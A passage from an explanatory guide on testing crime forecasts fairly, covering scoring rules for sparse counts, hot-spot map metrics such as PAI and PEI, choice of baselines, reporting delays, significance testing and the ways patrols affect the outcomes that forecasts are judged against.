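Converting errors back into crimes also helps. Mao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Crime Forecasting*, forecast daily counts in Philadelphia grid cells and reported that grouping the counts into bins improved performance. The lowest root mean squared error fell from 3.94 crimes on raw counts to 0.41 with five bins. But each bin was about 14 crimes wide, so 0.41 bins is roughly 5.8 crimes, a larger error than on the raw counts.

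A simulation can expose both overlap and leakage. The analyst generates independent counts with a constant known rate and runs them through the whole procedure, including the smoothing and scoring. No forecast can beat the known rate on average on such data, so if a model appears to do so consistently over many runs, the procedure is flawed.

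## Which scores measure skill on small counts and short horizons?

A test without leakage can still rank the wrong forecast highest if the score doesn't suit small counts. Most cells in a city record no burglary in most weeks, so some common scores favour a forecast of no crime anywhere.

### The all-zero forecast

Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. The mean and median are close in a busy precinct, but in a quiet cell the median is zero whenever a week without crime is more likely than not. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of no crime is e^(−L), which is above one half when the expected weekly count L is below 0.69.

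In such a cell, the expected absolute error is L for a forecast of zero and 2L · e^(−L) for a forecast of the true rate, L. At 0.1 burglaries a week, the errors are 0.10 and 0.18, so forecasting the true rate gives nearly twice the error of forecasting zero. A neural network trained to minimise absolute error will therefore learn to forecast zero across much of a city.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, found the same problem in a simulation of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true expected value each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician did much better on squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will apply, or asking them for a specific quantity,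 such as the mean, and using a score that rewards reporting it.

For crime counts, squared error is the safer choice, but it only weakly distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones when crime is rare. If the true rate is L, a forecast of zero has an expected squared error of L + L², while a forecast of L has an expected squared error of L. At 0.1 burglaries a week, forecasting the true rate instead of zero reduces the error by only 9 percent. In *Novel evaluation metrics for sparse spatio-temporal point process hotspot predictions*, Adepeju, Rosser and Cheng (2016) argue that the many zero counts make root mean squared error insensitive to performance in the hot spots, which matter most to the police.

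### Percentage errors and scaled errors

Percentage errors are undefined when the count is zero, and they favor low forecasts even if the analyst drops the zero counts. The percentage error can't exceed 100 percent when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when the forecast is too high. In a precinct with an underlying rate of 4 burglaries a week, the constant forecast with the lowest average percentage error is 3 after the weeks without burglaries are dropped.

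Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as a replacement. It divides a forecast's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error of one-step persistence over the training data:

MASE = mean |forecast error| / mean |y(t) − y(t−1)| in the training data

The invented precinct from the first section had 15, 10, 13 and 14 burglaries in its first four weeks. Those counts changed by 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3. Over weeks five to eight, the four-week average missed by a mean of 4.25 burglaries, and dividing that by 3 gives a MASE of 1.42. Persistence missed by 5 in the same weeks, for a MASE of 1.67. The four-week average therefore beat persistence even though its MASE is above 1. Both scores are above 1 because the counts changed less from week to week in the first four weeks. To compare a model with persistence,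 an analyst has to calculate the MASE of both.

Scaling makes errors comparable between large and small precincts, and it works when some counts are zero. It fails only if the training counts never change, as in a cell with no recorded crime. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports the measure because it suits the standard statistical test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate.

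However, MASE is still based on absolute error, so it can favor a forecast of all zeros. In a cell with 0.3 burglaries a week, forecasting the true rate gives an expected MASE of about 0.96, while forecasting zero gives about 0.65. Most of the 42,840 series of Walmart sales in the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* also had many zeros. The contest scored forecasts of expected sales with a squared version of the scaled error, which doesn't reward forecasting the median.

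Criminologists have used MASE for citywide counts, where zeros are rarer. Ashby (2020), in *Initial evidence on COVID-19 and crime in the United States*, fitted 93 models to weekly counts of different crimes in 18 large cities, and all had a MASE below 1. That is easy to achieve, because even a plain average would score about 0.71 if the crime rate were constant. Ashby also measured the errors on the same data used to fit the models, each of which had 51 separate terms for weeks of the year. He notes that errors on new data would usually be preferable, but the pandemic had made later weeks unsuitable for comparison.

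### Scoring probabilities

A forecast for a quiet cell is more useful if it gives the chance of no burglary, one burglary, two and so on. A score for such forecasts should be proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, recommend proper scores for counts. Three are common, and lower is better for each as written here:

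- **The logarithmic score** is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual count y. For a Poisson forecast with rate L, it equals L − y ln L + ln(y!).
- **Poisson deviance** is 2[y ln(y/L) − (y − L)], where the first term is zero if y is zero. It is twice the gap between the forecast's logarithmic score and the best score that any Poisson forecast could have had for that count.
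- **The ranked probability score** compares cumulative probabilities with the outcome. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, gives it as the sum over x = 0, 1, 2, … of (P(x) − 1[y ≤ x])². P(x) is the forecast chance of at most x crimes, and the bracket is 1 if the count was at most x and 0 if not.

For example, two forecasters might use Poisson distributions to predict weekly burglaries in a cell that averages 0.4 a week. One uses a rate of 0.4 and the other uses 0.1. Over the next ten weeks, seven weeks have no burglaries, two weeks have one burglary each, and one week has two.

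In a week with one burglary, the first forecast had put the chance of none at 67 percent and the chance of at most one at 94 percent. Its ranked probability score is 0.67² + (1 − 0.94)² plus a tiny remainder, or about 0.45. Averaging over all ten weeks gives these results:

| Score | Rate of 0.4 | Rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Mean squared error | 0.44 | 0.53 |
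| Logarithmic score | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| Poisson deviance | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The forecast of 0.1 scores better only on absolute error. The seemingly small difference in logarithmic score means that the forecast of 0.4 gave the ten weeks' counts nearly 13 times the probability that the forecast of 0.1 did.

The logarithmic score is infinite if a forecast assigns zero probability to something that then happens, however good the forecast was elsewhere. A persistence forecast treated as a Poisson rate gets an infinite score as soon as any cell has a burglary after a week without one. The ranked probability score stays finite in such cases. It equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on a single count, so analysts can use it to compare persistence with a full probability forecast.

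Deviance also depends on how much crime a place has. Even a forecaster who knows the true rate can expect a deviance of about 0.94 a week in this cell, but only 0.47 in a cell with a rate of 0.1. So a lower deviance in a city with less crime doesn't show that the forecast is more skillful.

Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime and new methods for measuring their accuracy*, propose the average logarithmic score for crime maps. They omit the minus sign, so higher is better. The score covers the whole city instead of just the hot spots, but it needs probabilities, so it can't score a map that only labels cells as hot or not.

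### Scoring a hot-spot map

For a map, let n be the number of crimes in the flagged cells, N the number in the whole city, and a/A the share of the area flagged. Let n* be the most crimes that the same number of cells could have caught. The main scores are:

- **Hit rate** = n/N
- **Predictive accuracy index (PAI)** = (n/N) / (a/A)
- **Prediction efficiency index (PEI)** = n/n*
- **Precision** = the share of flagged cells that had a crime
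- **Recall** = the share of cells with a crime that were flagged

Some studies use "recall" and "hit rate" for the same thing, but here recall counts cells and hit rate counts crimes.

The following invented grid has 20 equal cells. A model and last period's map each flag three of them, or 15 percent of the area.

| Cell | Last period | Model's forecast | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
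| B | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| H to T, each | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The model flags A, B and D, which have nine of the next period's 12 crimes. Last period's map flags A, D and F, which have six. The three cells with the most crimes, A, B and C, have ten.

| Score | Model | Last period's map |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 50% |
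| PAI | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| PEI | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 100% | 67% |
| Recall | 60% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.75 |

AUC uses the ranking of all 20 cells. Five cells had a crime and 15 did not, so there are 75 pairs of one cell with a crime and one without. The model ranks the cell with a crime higher in 72 of them, so its AUC is 72/75. Last period's map does so in 43 pairs and ties in 27. Each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 56.5/75. Most of the ties are between the 15 cells that had no crime last period, which the map can't rank against each other. A model can therefore get a much higher AUC than persistence just by using more than one period of data, and a long-run average would get much of the same gain.

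AUC can also look good when most alarms are false. Suppose a map flags half of the cells that will have a crime and 5 percent of those that won't. In a city of 10,000 cells where 2,000 will have a crime, it flags 1,000 correctly and 400 wrongly, so its precision is 71 percent. If only 100 cells will have a crime, it flags 50 correctly and 495 wrongly, and its precision is 9 percent. AUC can be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the two percentages at each cut-off.

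A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the map flags more cells, does show it. On the invented grid, the model reaches 100 percent recall by flagging seven cells, with 71 percent precision. Last period's map would have to flag the whole grid to be sure of including C and E, which would give it 25 percent precision. In *From Data to Action*, Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026) recommend reading both measures together. For aggravated assault and homicide in Newark, New Jersey, their best model had an AUC of 0.86, but at 50 percent recall only about 30 percent of its alarms were correct.

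Joshi and colleagues suggest giving each kind of outcome a value and adding up the results. In their example, a correct label, whether crime or no crime, is worth 1, a false alarm −0.5 and a missed cell −1. A department can choose values that reflect its priorities, but credit for correctly unflagged cells can outweigh everything else. If 1 percent of cells have a crime, a map that flags nothing averages 0.98 per cell out of a possible 1.

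### How the flagged area changes the score

PAI usually falls as a map flags more area, because the best cells come first. The model's map on the invented grid gives these results:

| Cells flagged | Crimes caught | PAI | PEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.7 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 12 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Last period's map also has a PAI of 8.3 if it flags only cell A. Anyone who compared that score with the score of the model's three-cell map would wrongly conclude that persistence was better. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana call the general problem the "top k trap". Their best model had a PAI of 2.57 when it flagged about a third of the cells and 3.92 when it flagged a tenth.

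PAI doubles whether the hit rate doubles or the area halves. Flaxman and colleagues give the example of a map that catches 10 percent of crime in 0.4 percent of the city, for a PAI of 25. Catching 20 percent in the same area would raise the PAI to 50, and so would catching the same 10 percent in half the area. A police department is unlikely to value the two improvements equally, because only the first catches more crime.

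The map with the highest PEI can differ from the one with the highest PAI. If the rules allowed between three and seven flagged cells, a forecaster would flag three to maximise PAI and seven to maximise PEI. Flaxman and colleagues faced this choice in the Portland contest, which gave separate prizes for the two scores. Portland has so few burglaries in a week that a perfect map could cover them all in a very small area. Once n* equals N, it stops growing, so flagging another cell can only raise the PEI or leave it unchanged. Flaxman and colleagues therefore flagged the largest area allowed for the rarer crimes, accepting a lower PAI.

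Mohler and Porter point out that PAI and PEI are equivalent when the flagged area is fixed. This holds for maps on the same grid, but the contest let teams design their own grids, and n* depends on the grid. Suppose a grid of smaller cells would have allowed a perfect forecaster to catch all 12 crimes in 15 percent of the area. A map on that grid that caught nine would have a PEI of 0.75 instead of 0.90, but the same PAI.

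Joshi and colleagues object that PAI can prefer a map that finds fewer hot spots. In their invented city, the top hot spot has 10 percent of the crime in 1 percent of the area, and the top three have 27 percent in 3 percent. The first map has a PAI of 10 and the second only 9. Their penalised PAI raises the area share to a power between 0 and 1:

PPAI = (n/N) / (a/A)^α

With α = 0 this is the hit rate, and with α = 1 it is PAI. They give two ways to set α. The simpler one sets α to the map's hit rate, so the map with three hot spots scores 0.70 and the map with one scores 0.16. But this rewards large areas too much. Flagging all 15 hot spots in their example, or 42 percent of the city, scores 1.71. Even flagging the entire city scores 1, more than the map of the top three.

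The other way is to choose α so that the score peaks at the area police can patrol. For 2 percent of the invented city, this method gives α = 0.9. The top two hot spots together then score 6.42, compared with 6.31 for the top one alone and 6.34 for the top three, so the peak is nearly flat.

A simpler solution is to set the flagged area first, based on how many cells officers can visit, and compare all maps at that size. Hit rate, PAI, PEI and the penalised PAI then rank maps on the same grid in the same order. *Optimal prediction threshold and spatial characteristics of burglary crime across cities* reports precision, hit rate, PAI and PEI together for eight cities, which is useful when the flagged area varies.

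### Compact and stable maps

Two maps can flag areas that contain the same number of crimes but differ in how easily officers can patrol them. Adepeju and colleagues therefore add three measures to hit rate and PAI.

The clumpiness index measures whether flagged cells touch one another. It runs from −1 for a checkerboard through 0 for a random scatter to 1 for maximum clustering. A self-exciting model was the most accurate of four methods for burglary in the London borough of Camden, but its hot spots were scattered almost at random, with a clumpiness of 0.02 compared with 0.50 for a kernel density map.

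The dynamic variability index is the share of flagged cells that are new since the previous map. On the invented grid, persistence flags A, D and F in one period and A, B and C in the next, so its index is two-thirds. A map based on a long-run average would hardly change. Stability is convenient for planning, but the index does not measure accuracy, because any map that never changes gets a perfect score of zero.

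Complementarity counts the crimes that only one method predicted. On the invented grid, the model predicted three crimes that last period's map missed, and the map predicted none that the model missed, so a department using the model would have gained nothing in that period by also using the map.

### Which baseline should a skill score use?

Anyone can raise a model's skill score by choosing a worse baseline. In the precinct with a slowly drifting rate from the section on smoothing, the expected squared error is 41 for persistence, 25 for the best exponential smoothing and 20 for someone who knows next week's rate. Three hypothetical models would have these scores:

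| Model's squared error | Skill against persistence | Skill against smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | −20% |
| 25 | 39% | 0% |
| 24 | 41% | 4% |

The first model looks useful when compared with persistence, but it is worse than smoothing. The third model improves on smoothing by 4 percent. No model could improve on smoothing by more than 20 percent, so the third model achieves a fifth of the possible improvement.

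If a study reports only skill against persistence, a reader who knows the smoothed baseline's own skill can convert it:

skill against smoothing = 1 − (1 − model's skill) / (1 − smoothing's skill)

Both skill scores on the right are measured against persistence and must come from the same data. A study should report the model's skill against both persistence and the strongest smoothed baseline. Persistence needs no tuning, so skill against it means the same thing in every study, while skill against the smoothed baseline shows what the model adds. The analyst should choose the smoothed baseline using earlier data, as with the model's own settings.

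A forecast map also needs to be compared with both last period's map and a map of average crime over the past year. Suppose the yearly map flags cells A, B and F on the invented grid, which together have eight crimes. The model misses three crimes, last period's map misses six and the yearly map misses four. If the error is the number of crimes missed, the model's skill is 50 percent against last period's map but 25 percent against the yearly one.

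PAI implicitly compares a forecast with random flagging, which would score 1 on average. That reference is too weak. Adepeju and colleagues tested a slightly better rule, which picks cells at random from those with any crime of that type on record. For shoplifting in Camden, with 20 percent of the area flagged, the rule had a PAI of 4.08 out of a possible 5, higher than the 3.72 of a kernel density map. Shoplifting happens only where there are shops, so a forecast can get an impressive-looking PAI just by using which cells have had any.

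Averaging a separate skill score for each place, as Hamill and Juras recommend for weather forecasts, doesn't work for cells with few crimes. A cell that averages 0.1 burglaries a week has a 61 percent chance of having none in five weeks. Persistence then has no error over the last four weeks, and calculating the skill score would mean dividing by zero. Adding up the errors of all cells before dividing avoids this, and is fair as long as the baseline uses each cell's own past.

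Persistence is not a usable baseline for logarithmic scores, because its score is infinite whenever it forecasts a rate of zero and a crime occurs. The shrunken average from the section on smoothing is better because it never sets a cell's rate to exactly zero. For logarithmic scores, a difference between the forecast and the baseline is clearer than a ratio.

### Why each horizon needs its own score

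Skill can rise with the horizon against one baseline while it falls against another. Let r be the correlation between counts as far apart as the horizon, and take the blend of the latest count and the long-run mean from the second section. Its skill is (1 − r)/2 against persistence and r² against the historical average. If r starts at 0.8 and shrinks by the same factor each week, the results are:

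| Weeks ahead | r | Skill against persistence | Skill against historical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 10% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 18% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 30% | 17% |
| 8 | 0.17 | 42% | 3% |
| 13 | 0.05 | 47% | under 1% |

The blend is less accurate at longer horizons, but its skill against persistence rises because persistence loses accuracy faster. Pooling all 13 weekly horizons gives a skill of 39 percent against persistence and 14 percent against the average. A commander couldn't tell from either figure that the forecast is valuable for next week but no better than the average three months ahead.

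MASE can mislead for the same reason. Hyndman and Koehler report it separately for each horizon, but always divide by the error of persistence one step ahead. In this example, at eight weeks ahead, persistence would have a MASE of about 2 and the blend about 1.6. A reader who required a MASE below 1 would reject the blend, even though it is better than persistence at that horizon.

Forecasting the total over a longer window is a different task. In the Portland contest, the windows ran from one week to three months and all began on the same day. One of Mohler and Porter's maps caught one of the 20 burglaries in the first week, for a PAI of 29.5. Catching a second burglary would have doubled the score, and catching none would have reduced it to zero. The map for the three-month window caught eight of 268, so each burglary affected the score less. Scores for short windows need many repeated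 forecasts to be reliable.

### Matching the score to the purpose

The right score depends on what the police will do with the forecast. In each case below, the baselines should have the same horizon as the model and, for maps, flag the same total area.

| Purpose | Score | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Plan staffing from expected counts | Mean squared error | Persistence and seasonally adjusted smoothing |
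| Compare accuracy across busy precincts of different sizes | MASE | Persistence and seasonally adjusted smoothing |
| Estimate the chance of crime in quiet cells | Logarithmic score or Poisson deviance | Shrunken average for each cell |
| Choose a fixed number of cells to patrol | Hit rate, with the number of crimes caught | Last period's map and the best smoothed map |
| Limit visits to cells where nothing happens | Precision | Last period's map and the best smoothed map |
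| Rank every cell in a city | Precision-recall curve and AUC | Long-run average for each cell |
| Warn of large rises | Precision and recall of the alarms | Smoothing, set to raise as many alarms |

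## How should a test be run so that skill is not luck?

A model can win a test by luck, or because the test gave it information that a forecaster would not have had on the day. A sound test guards against both:

1. Fix the target, area, horizon and score before seeing any results. One choice would be the burglaries that each precinct records from Monday to Sunday, forecast on Monday morning and scored by squared error.
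2. On each forecast date, give the model and the baseline only the data available that morning.
3. Choose the settings of both on earlier data, with equal care.
4. Save both forecasts, move the date forward a week, add the new data and repeat.
5. Compare the two sets of errors week by week.

Forecasters call the fourth step a rolling-origin or rolling-horizon test. Gorr and Olligschlaeger used it in Pittsburgh because it produces the most forecasts from one series, under varied conditions. Their smoothing methods used the latest five years of data, while their regressions used only three so that the coefficients could change as crime patterns did. Their neural network used all the available data because networks need large samples.

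Researchers often neglect the third step for the baseline. In the slowly drifting precinct from the section on smoothing, exponential smoothing has a mean squared error of 25 at its best weight, 0.2, and 28 at a weight of 0.5. A model with an error of 26.6 would therefore have 5 percent less error than the baseline with a weight of 0.5, but 6 percent more than the baseline with the best weight. Gorr and Olligschlaeger avoided this problem by using the winner of their first experiment as the baseline for the second. Both experiments covered the same 36 months, which if anything gave the baseline a slight advantage.

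### Last week's count may be incomplete

Persistence needs last week's count, which may not be available yet on Monday morning. The Chicago Police Department's *Crimes*, a public dataset that many forecasting studies use, leaves out the most recent seven days. An outside forecaster would have to repeat the count from two weeks ago. If counts one week apart correlate at 0.8 and counts two weeks apart at 0.64, using the older count raises the squared error of persistence by 80 percent.

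Elsewhere the count exists but is too low. In *The 10 Do's and 500 Don'ts*, Asher checked how many of the vehicle burglaries attended by New Orleans officers already had a written report in the police records system. The share was 60 percent for the latest two weeks and 97 percent for incidents in late July, some weeks earlier.

Suppose a precinct has a constant rate of 20 burglaries a week and the latest week's count is 60 percent complete. The mean squared errors are then:

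| Forecast | Final records | Records available on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 40 | 96 |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.2 | 22.2 | 24.5 |

Smoothing loses much less accuracy because it gives the incomplete week only a fifth of the weight. Its skill against persistence is 44 percent on final records and 75 percent on the records available on the day. A study that uses final records therefore makes every forecast look more accurate than it would have been, especially forecasts that rely on the last few days, including persistence and any complex model that depends on near repeats.

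The simplest fix is to divide the latest count by its usual completeness, here 0.6. This reduces the error of persistence from 96 to 53, though not to 40, because scaling up a partial count also scales up its noise. Epidemiologists call such corrections nowcasting. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes a cruder method for dengue haemorrhagic fever in Thailand, where the health ministry received only 75 percent of cases within ten weeks. The forecasters ignored the latest 12 weeks of data.

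A single correction factor for reporting delays may not suit every place. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) examines a database of political violence and protest. For one week in June 2024, the database listed 445 events in Africa at the end of that month and 870 by December. Events with more deaths appeared sooner, and the delays differed between countries. If police precincts differ in the same way, a map of last week's crime will show too little crime in precincts that report slowly.

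To test a forecast on the data available when it was made, researchers need dated copies of the records. Razakason and colleagues downloaded the database every Sunday for almost a year, because its timestamps change whenever someone edits an entry and so don't show when an event first appeared. Where old copies exist, a researcher can run the test twice, once on the original data and once on the revised data. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, did this for eight models of US inflation and found only small differences in accuracy between the two, almost none of them statistically significant. But the inflation figures they forecast hardly change after publication, and a police count that is 40 percent short is a much bigger problem.

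This delay is shorter for emergency calls because dispatchers log them at once, but the data can still be published late. The 2017 Portland contest used emergency calls, and its organisers posted the last day of data only after the entry deadline. Flaxman and colleagues recovered some of that day's calls from Twitter posts.

#### Later revisions

Police also revise counts that are already complete. The NYPD files each crime under the date someone reported it, so late reports don't change an old week's count, but reclassification does, for example when police upgrade a misdemeanour assault to a felony after seeing medical records. Vital City's *Why the actual state of crime might be worse than initially trumpeted* (2026) compared first and later figures for 95 months and found that the later total for major crimes was higher every time, by 2.7 percent on average. Revisions raised the counts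 for burglary by 5.0 percent and murder by 13.5 percent, and lowered the count for car theft by about 1 percent.

These revisions distort the seasonal naive forecast because last year's count has had a year to rise and this year's has not. The New York week in the first section had 167 burglaries, 23 percent fewer than the 217 a year earlier. If the new figure later rises by 5 percent, the fall will be 19 percent.

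Revisions can lower crime counts as well as raise them. Police Scotland's *Management Information Revisions Analysis* shows that the count of recorded crimes for April to December 2017 was revised down by 1.4 percent over the following year, from 188,687 to 186,069. The researcher should therefore decide in advance which version of the count to score forecasts against, such as the one available 50 days later.

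### What one burglary proves

In the first week of the Portland contest, one of Mohler and Porter's maps flagged the location of one of the 20 burglaries. Its PAI, the share of crime in the flagged area divided by the share of area flagged, was 29.5.

The hit rate was 5 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.1 to 25 percent. The map flagged about 0.17 percent of the city, so that interval gives a PAI between 0.7, which is worse than flagging cells at random, and 147.

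Mohler and Porter's three-month map gives a better idea of what such a score means. It caught eight of 268 burglaries, a hit rate of 3 percent and a PAI of 17.6. A map with exactly that hit rate, tested on weeks of 20 burglaries, would score as follows:

| Burglaries caught | PAI | Share of weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 29.5 | 34% |
| 2 or more | 59 or more | 12% |

It would almost never score near 17.6, because no whole number of burglaries gives that result.

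For street crime, the first week was much more informative. The best map caught 99 of 629 incidents, for a PAI of 92.8, and the interval runs from about 77 to 111. (Both intervals treat crimes as independent. Clustering would make them wider.)

The number of crimes caught thus matters more than the number of cells or days. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes a similar argument about forecasts of extreme values, where the number of extreme events is the effective sample size. When two maps are compared, even fewer crimes count, because a crime that both maps catch, or both miss, doesn't favour either. Suppose some burglaries are caught by only one map, and that map is always the model's. If the model's map and the baseline's were equally good, either would have been equally likely to catch each of those burglaries. Five such burglaries would not be significant at the 5 percent level, but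 six would be. At a hit rate of 3 percent and 20 burglaries a week, a map needs about ten weeks to catch six burglaries, including any that the other map also catches.

Over the first two weeks in Portland, one of Mohler and Porter's burglary models had a PAI of 28.7 and the other 14.4. The first had correctly predicted two of the 41 burglaries and the second had predicted one.

### Comparing errors week by week

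Two forecasts of the same week usually miss in the same direction, because the same unexpected rise or fall in crime affects both errors. A paired test removes this shared error by using only the difference between the two forecasts' errors.

The standard version is the Diebold-Mariano test. For each week t, the analyst subtracts the model's squared error from the baseline's to get a difference d(t). Over T weeks, the test statistic is

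DM = (mean of d) / √(σ² / T)

where σ² is the long-run variance of the differences. It includes the covariances between weeks as well as the ordinary variance, since a run of similar weeks contains less information than the same number of unrelated ones. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. Squared error is only one option. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) writes the test for any proper score, so it also works with the logarithmic score or the ranked probability score.

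In the invented precinct from the first section, the squared errors of persistence in weeks five to eight were 49, 9, 1 and 81, and those of the four-week average were 36, 1, 4 and 64. The differences are 13, 8, −3 and 17, with a mean of 8.75 and a standard error of 4.3. Ignoring any covariance between weeks, the statistic is 2.0, which is just significant by the large-sample rule, but four weeks are far too few for that rule. An ordinary t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in the variance, gives a p-value of 14 percent. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) describes the same weakness in small samples and a correction that accounts for the uncertainty in σ².

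Adding week nine weakens the evidence, even though the average won that week easily. The difference of 63 raises the average's skill from 0.25 to 0.48, but one week now supplies most of the apparent gain, and the differences vary so much that the statistic drops to 1.7.

If an analyst forecasts more than one week ahead every week, even an ideal model's errors can be correlated, and σ² has to include their covariances. For forecasts four weeks ahead, errors up to three weeks apart can be correlated.

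#### Why cells don't count as separate tests

A grid of 500 cells tested for a year gives 26,000 cell-weeks, but these are not independent trials, because warm weather or a holiday affects many cells at once. If the error differences of any two cells in the same week correlate at only 0.01, the variance of the citywide average is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about six, times what it would be if the cells were independent. The 26,000 cell-weeks then give about as much information as 4,300 independent ones.

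Block resampling by week allows for cells in the same week being related. The analyst draws 52 weeks at random from the year, with replacement, keeping all 500 cells of each drawn week together, and computes the skill score for those weeks. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95 percent of the scores form an interval for the skill. If neighbouring weeks are also related, the analyst draws runs of several weeks instead of single ones.

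Gorr and Olligschlaeger ran paired t-tests on forecasts for 141 cells over 36 months. They appear to have treated each cell-month as a separate observation, so some of their significant results may be weaker than they look. They also ran separate tests for months in which crime had actually risen or fallen sharply. This suits commanders, who are interested in large changes, but a model that predicts large rises too often will do well when tested only on large rises.

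### How many weeks does a 5 percent gain take?

Suppose the baseline has a mean squared error of 100 in a precinct and the model has one of 95. In the most favourable case, the baseline makes the same error e as the model plus an independent extra error u with a variance of 5. The weekly difference is then

d = (e + u)² − e² = 2eu + u²

The weekly gain has a mean of 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is √(4 × 95 × 5 + 2 × 5²), or about 44. So the gain is real but small compared with how much it varies from week to week.

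For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, the mean has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The number of weeks needed is (2.8 × 44 / 5)², or about 610, which is nearly 12 years. Larger gains take much less time:

| True reduction in squared error | Weeks needed in one precinct |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 610 |
| 10% | about 300 |
| 20% | about 140 |
| 40% | about 60 |

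The model will usually make some mistakes that the baseline avoids, so the correlation between their errors will usually be lower than the 0.97 in the favourable case. If it is 0.9, detecting the 5 percent gain takes about 2,300 weeks.

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. A test period typically has to exceed 100 observations before a 20 percent cut in mean squared error is significant. With 160 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' forecast errors, the cut still has to be about 11 percent. With 80 observations, strong correlation in the errors from one period to the next raises the required cut from 15 to 37 percent.

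Waiting 12 years is impractical, so researchers pool precincts. If the error differences were independent across 50 precincts, 12 weeks would be enough. If they correlate at 0.1 between precincts, the test would take about 72 weeks, which is still feasible with past records. The pooled result applies to the average precinct and may not hold for a particular one.

For this reason, small gaps in published comparisons deserve some doubt. In Cohen and Gorr's follow-up study, which extended the Pittsburgh data to 2001, smoothing beat seasonally adjusted persistence by 3 percent over 84 months of forecasts, in only the three busiest of the six precincts. That gap could easily be luck, but the much larger gap between smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast is harder to attribute to luck.

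### Trying many grids and settings

Suppose an analyst tries 100 settings, each of which produces a different map with a true hit rate of 3 percent. If the analyst scores the maps on a single week with 20 burglaries, and their hits are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one map catches three or more. That map's PAI would be at least 88, five times its true value. Real maps overlap, so 100 settings give fewer than 100 independent chances, but the best score in a large search will still usually be too high.

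Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that when researchers fit several models and compare them on the same data, one is quite likely to beat a simple benchmark by a wide margin, even if the benchmark is the true model. Researchers would have to try far more models to beat the benchmark by luck on new data. That protection disappears if they keep testing on the same period and adjusting the model after each test.

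Less obvious choices also give a tester more chances to find a lucky result. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that someone who tries several lengths of fitting window can report the one that gives a significant result. They propose tests that cover a whole range of lengths. With crime maps, a tester could do the same with the cell size, the angle of the grid or the first week of the test.

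The usual safeguard is to divide the record into three successive periods. Researchers fit the models on the first, choose settings on the second and use the third only once, for the final score. The second period has to be long enough for the choice to be reliable. For each of 20 combinations of crime type and window, Mohler and Porter chose between two models based on the models' results in spring 2016. In the 2017 contest, the chosen model did better in only nine. The windows overlapped and many of the differences between the models were tiny, so this doesn't show that the choice was harmful, but it seems to have helped little.

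In a prospective test, forecasters submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, which rules out both leakage and searching through the test data. The Portland contest worked this way, but all its forecast windows started on the same day, so it tested each weekly map only once. A retrospective test can cover hundreds of weeks but relies on the researchers to avoid both problems.

After the contest, Flaxman and colleagues rolled their model forward through the 13 weeks, making a separate forecast for each week. The scores varied about as much as they expected from chance, with little sign that the model had merely fitted the past. Thirteen weeks is still a short test for burglary, but it is much better evidence than the first week alone.

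### When patrols change the outcome

Police may act on a crime forecast and change the outcome it is judged against. If they send patrols to a flagged cell and prevent two of its ten expected burglaries, an accurate forecast of ten will look two too high. Patrols can also move crime. In an example from Gorr and Olligschlaeger, a drug crackdown pushes dealing into a nearby area the following month, which counts against a map that didn't flag that area.

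Patrols can also make a forecast look better than it was, because officers record crimes they would otherwise have missed. Suppose a cell would have ten drug offences a month without extra patrols, and the police would record four. With the extra patrols, there are eight offences and the police record six, so crime is 20 percent lower but recorded crime is 50 percent higher. Next month, a persistence map will rank the cell higher, and more patrols will find more offences there.

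Flaxman and colleagues note that people often confuse forecasts of crime with forecasts of crime reported to the police. The problem is greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. A high hit rate for drug arrests may show mainly that the model has learned where officers go. The problem is smaller for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

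The cleanest test withholds the forecasts from patrol commanders until it ends. If the department wants to use them immediately, it can withhold the extra patrols from a random selection of flagged cells and score the forecasts there. Calls from the public are a safer outcome to measure than arrests. These steps don't remove the effect of ordinary patrols, which already concentrate on last month's hot spots and so affect the baseline's score as well as the model's.

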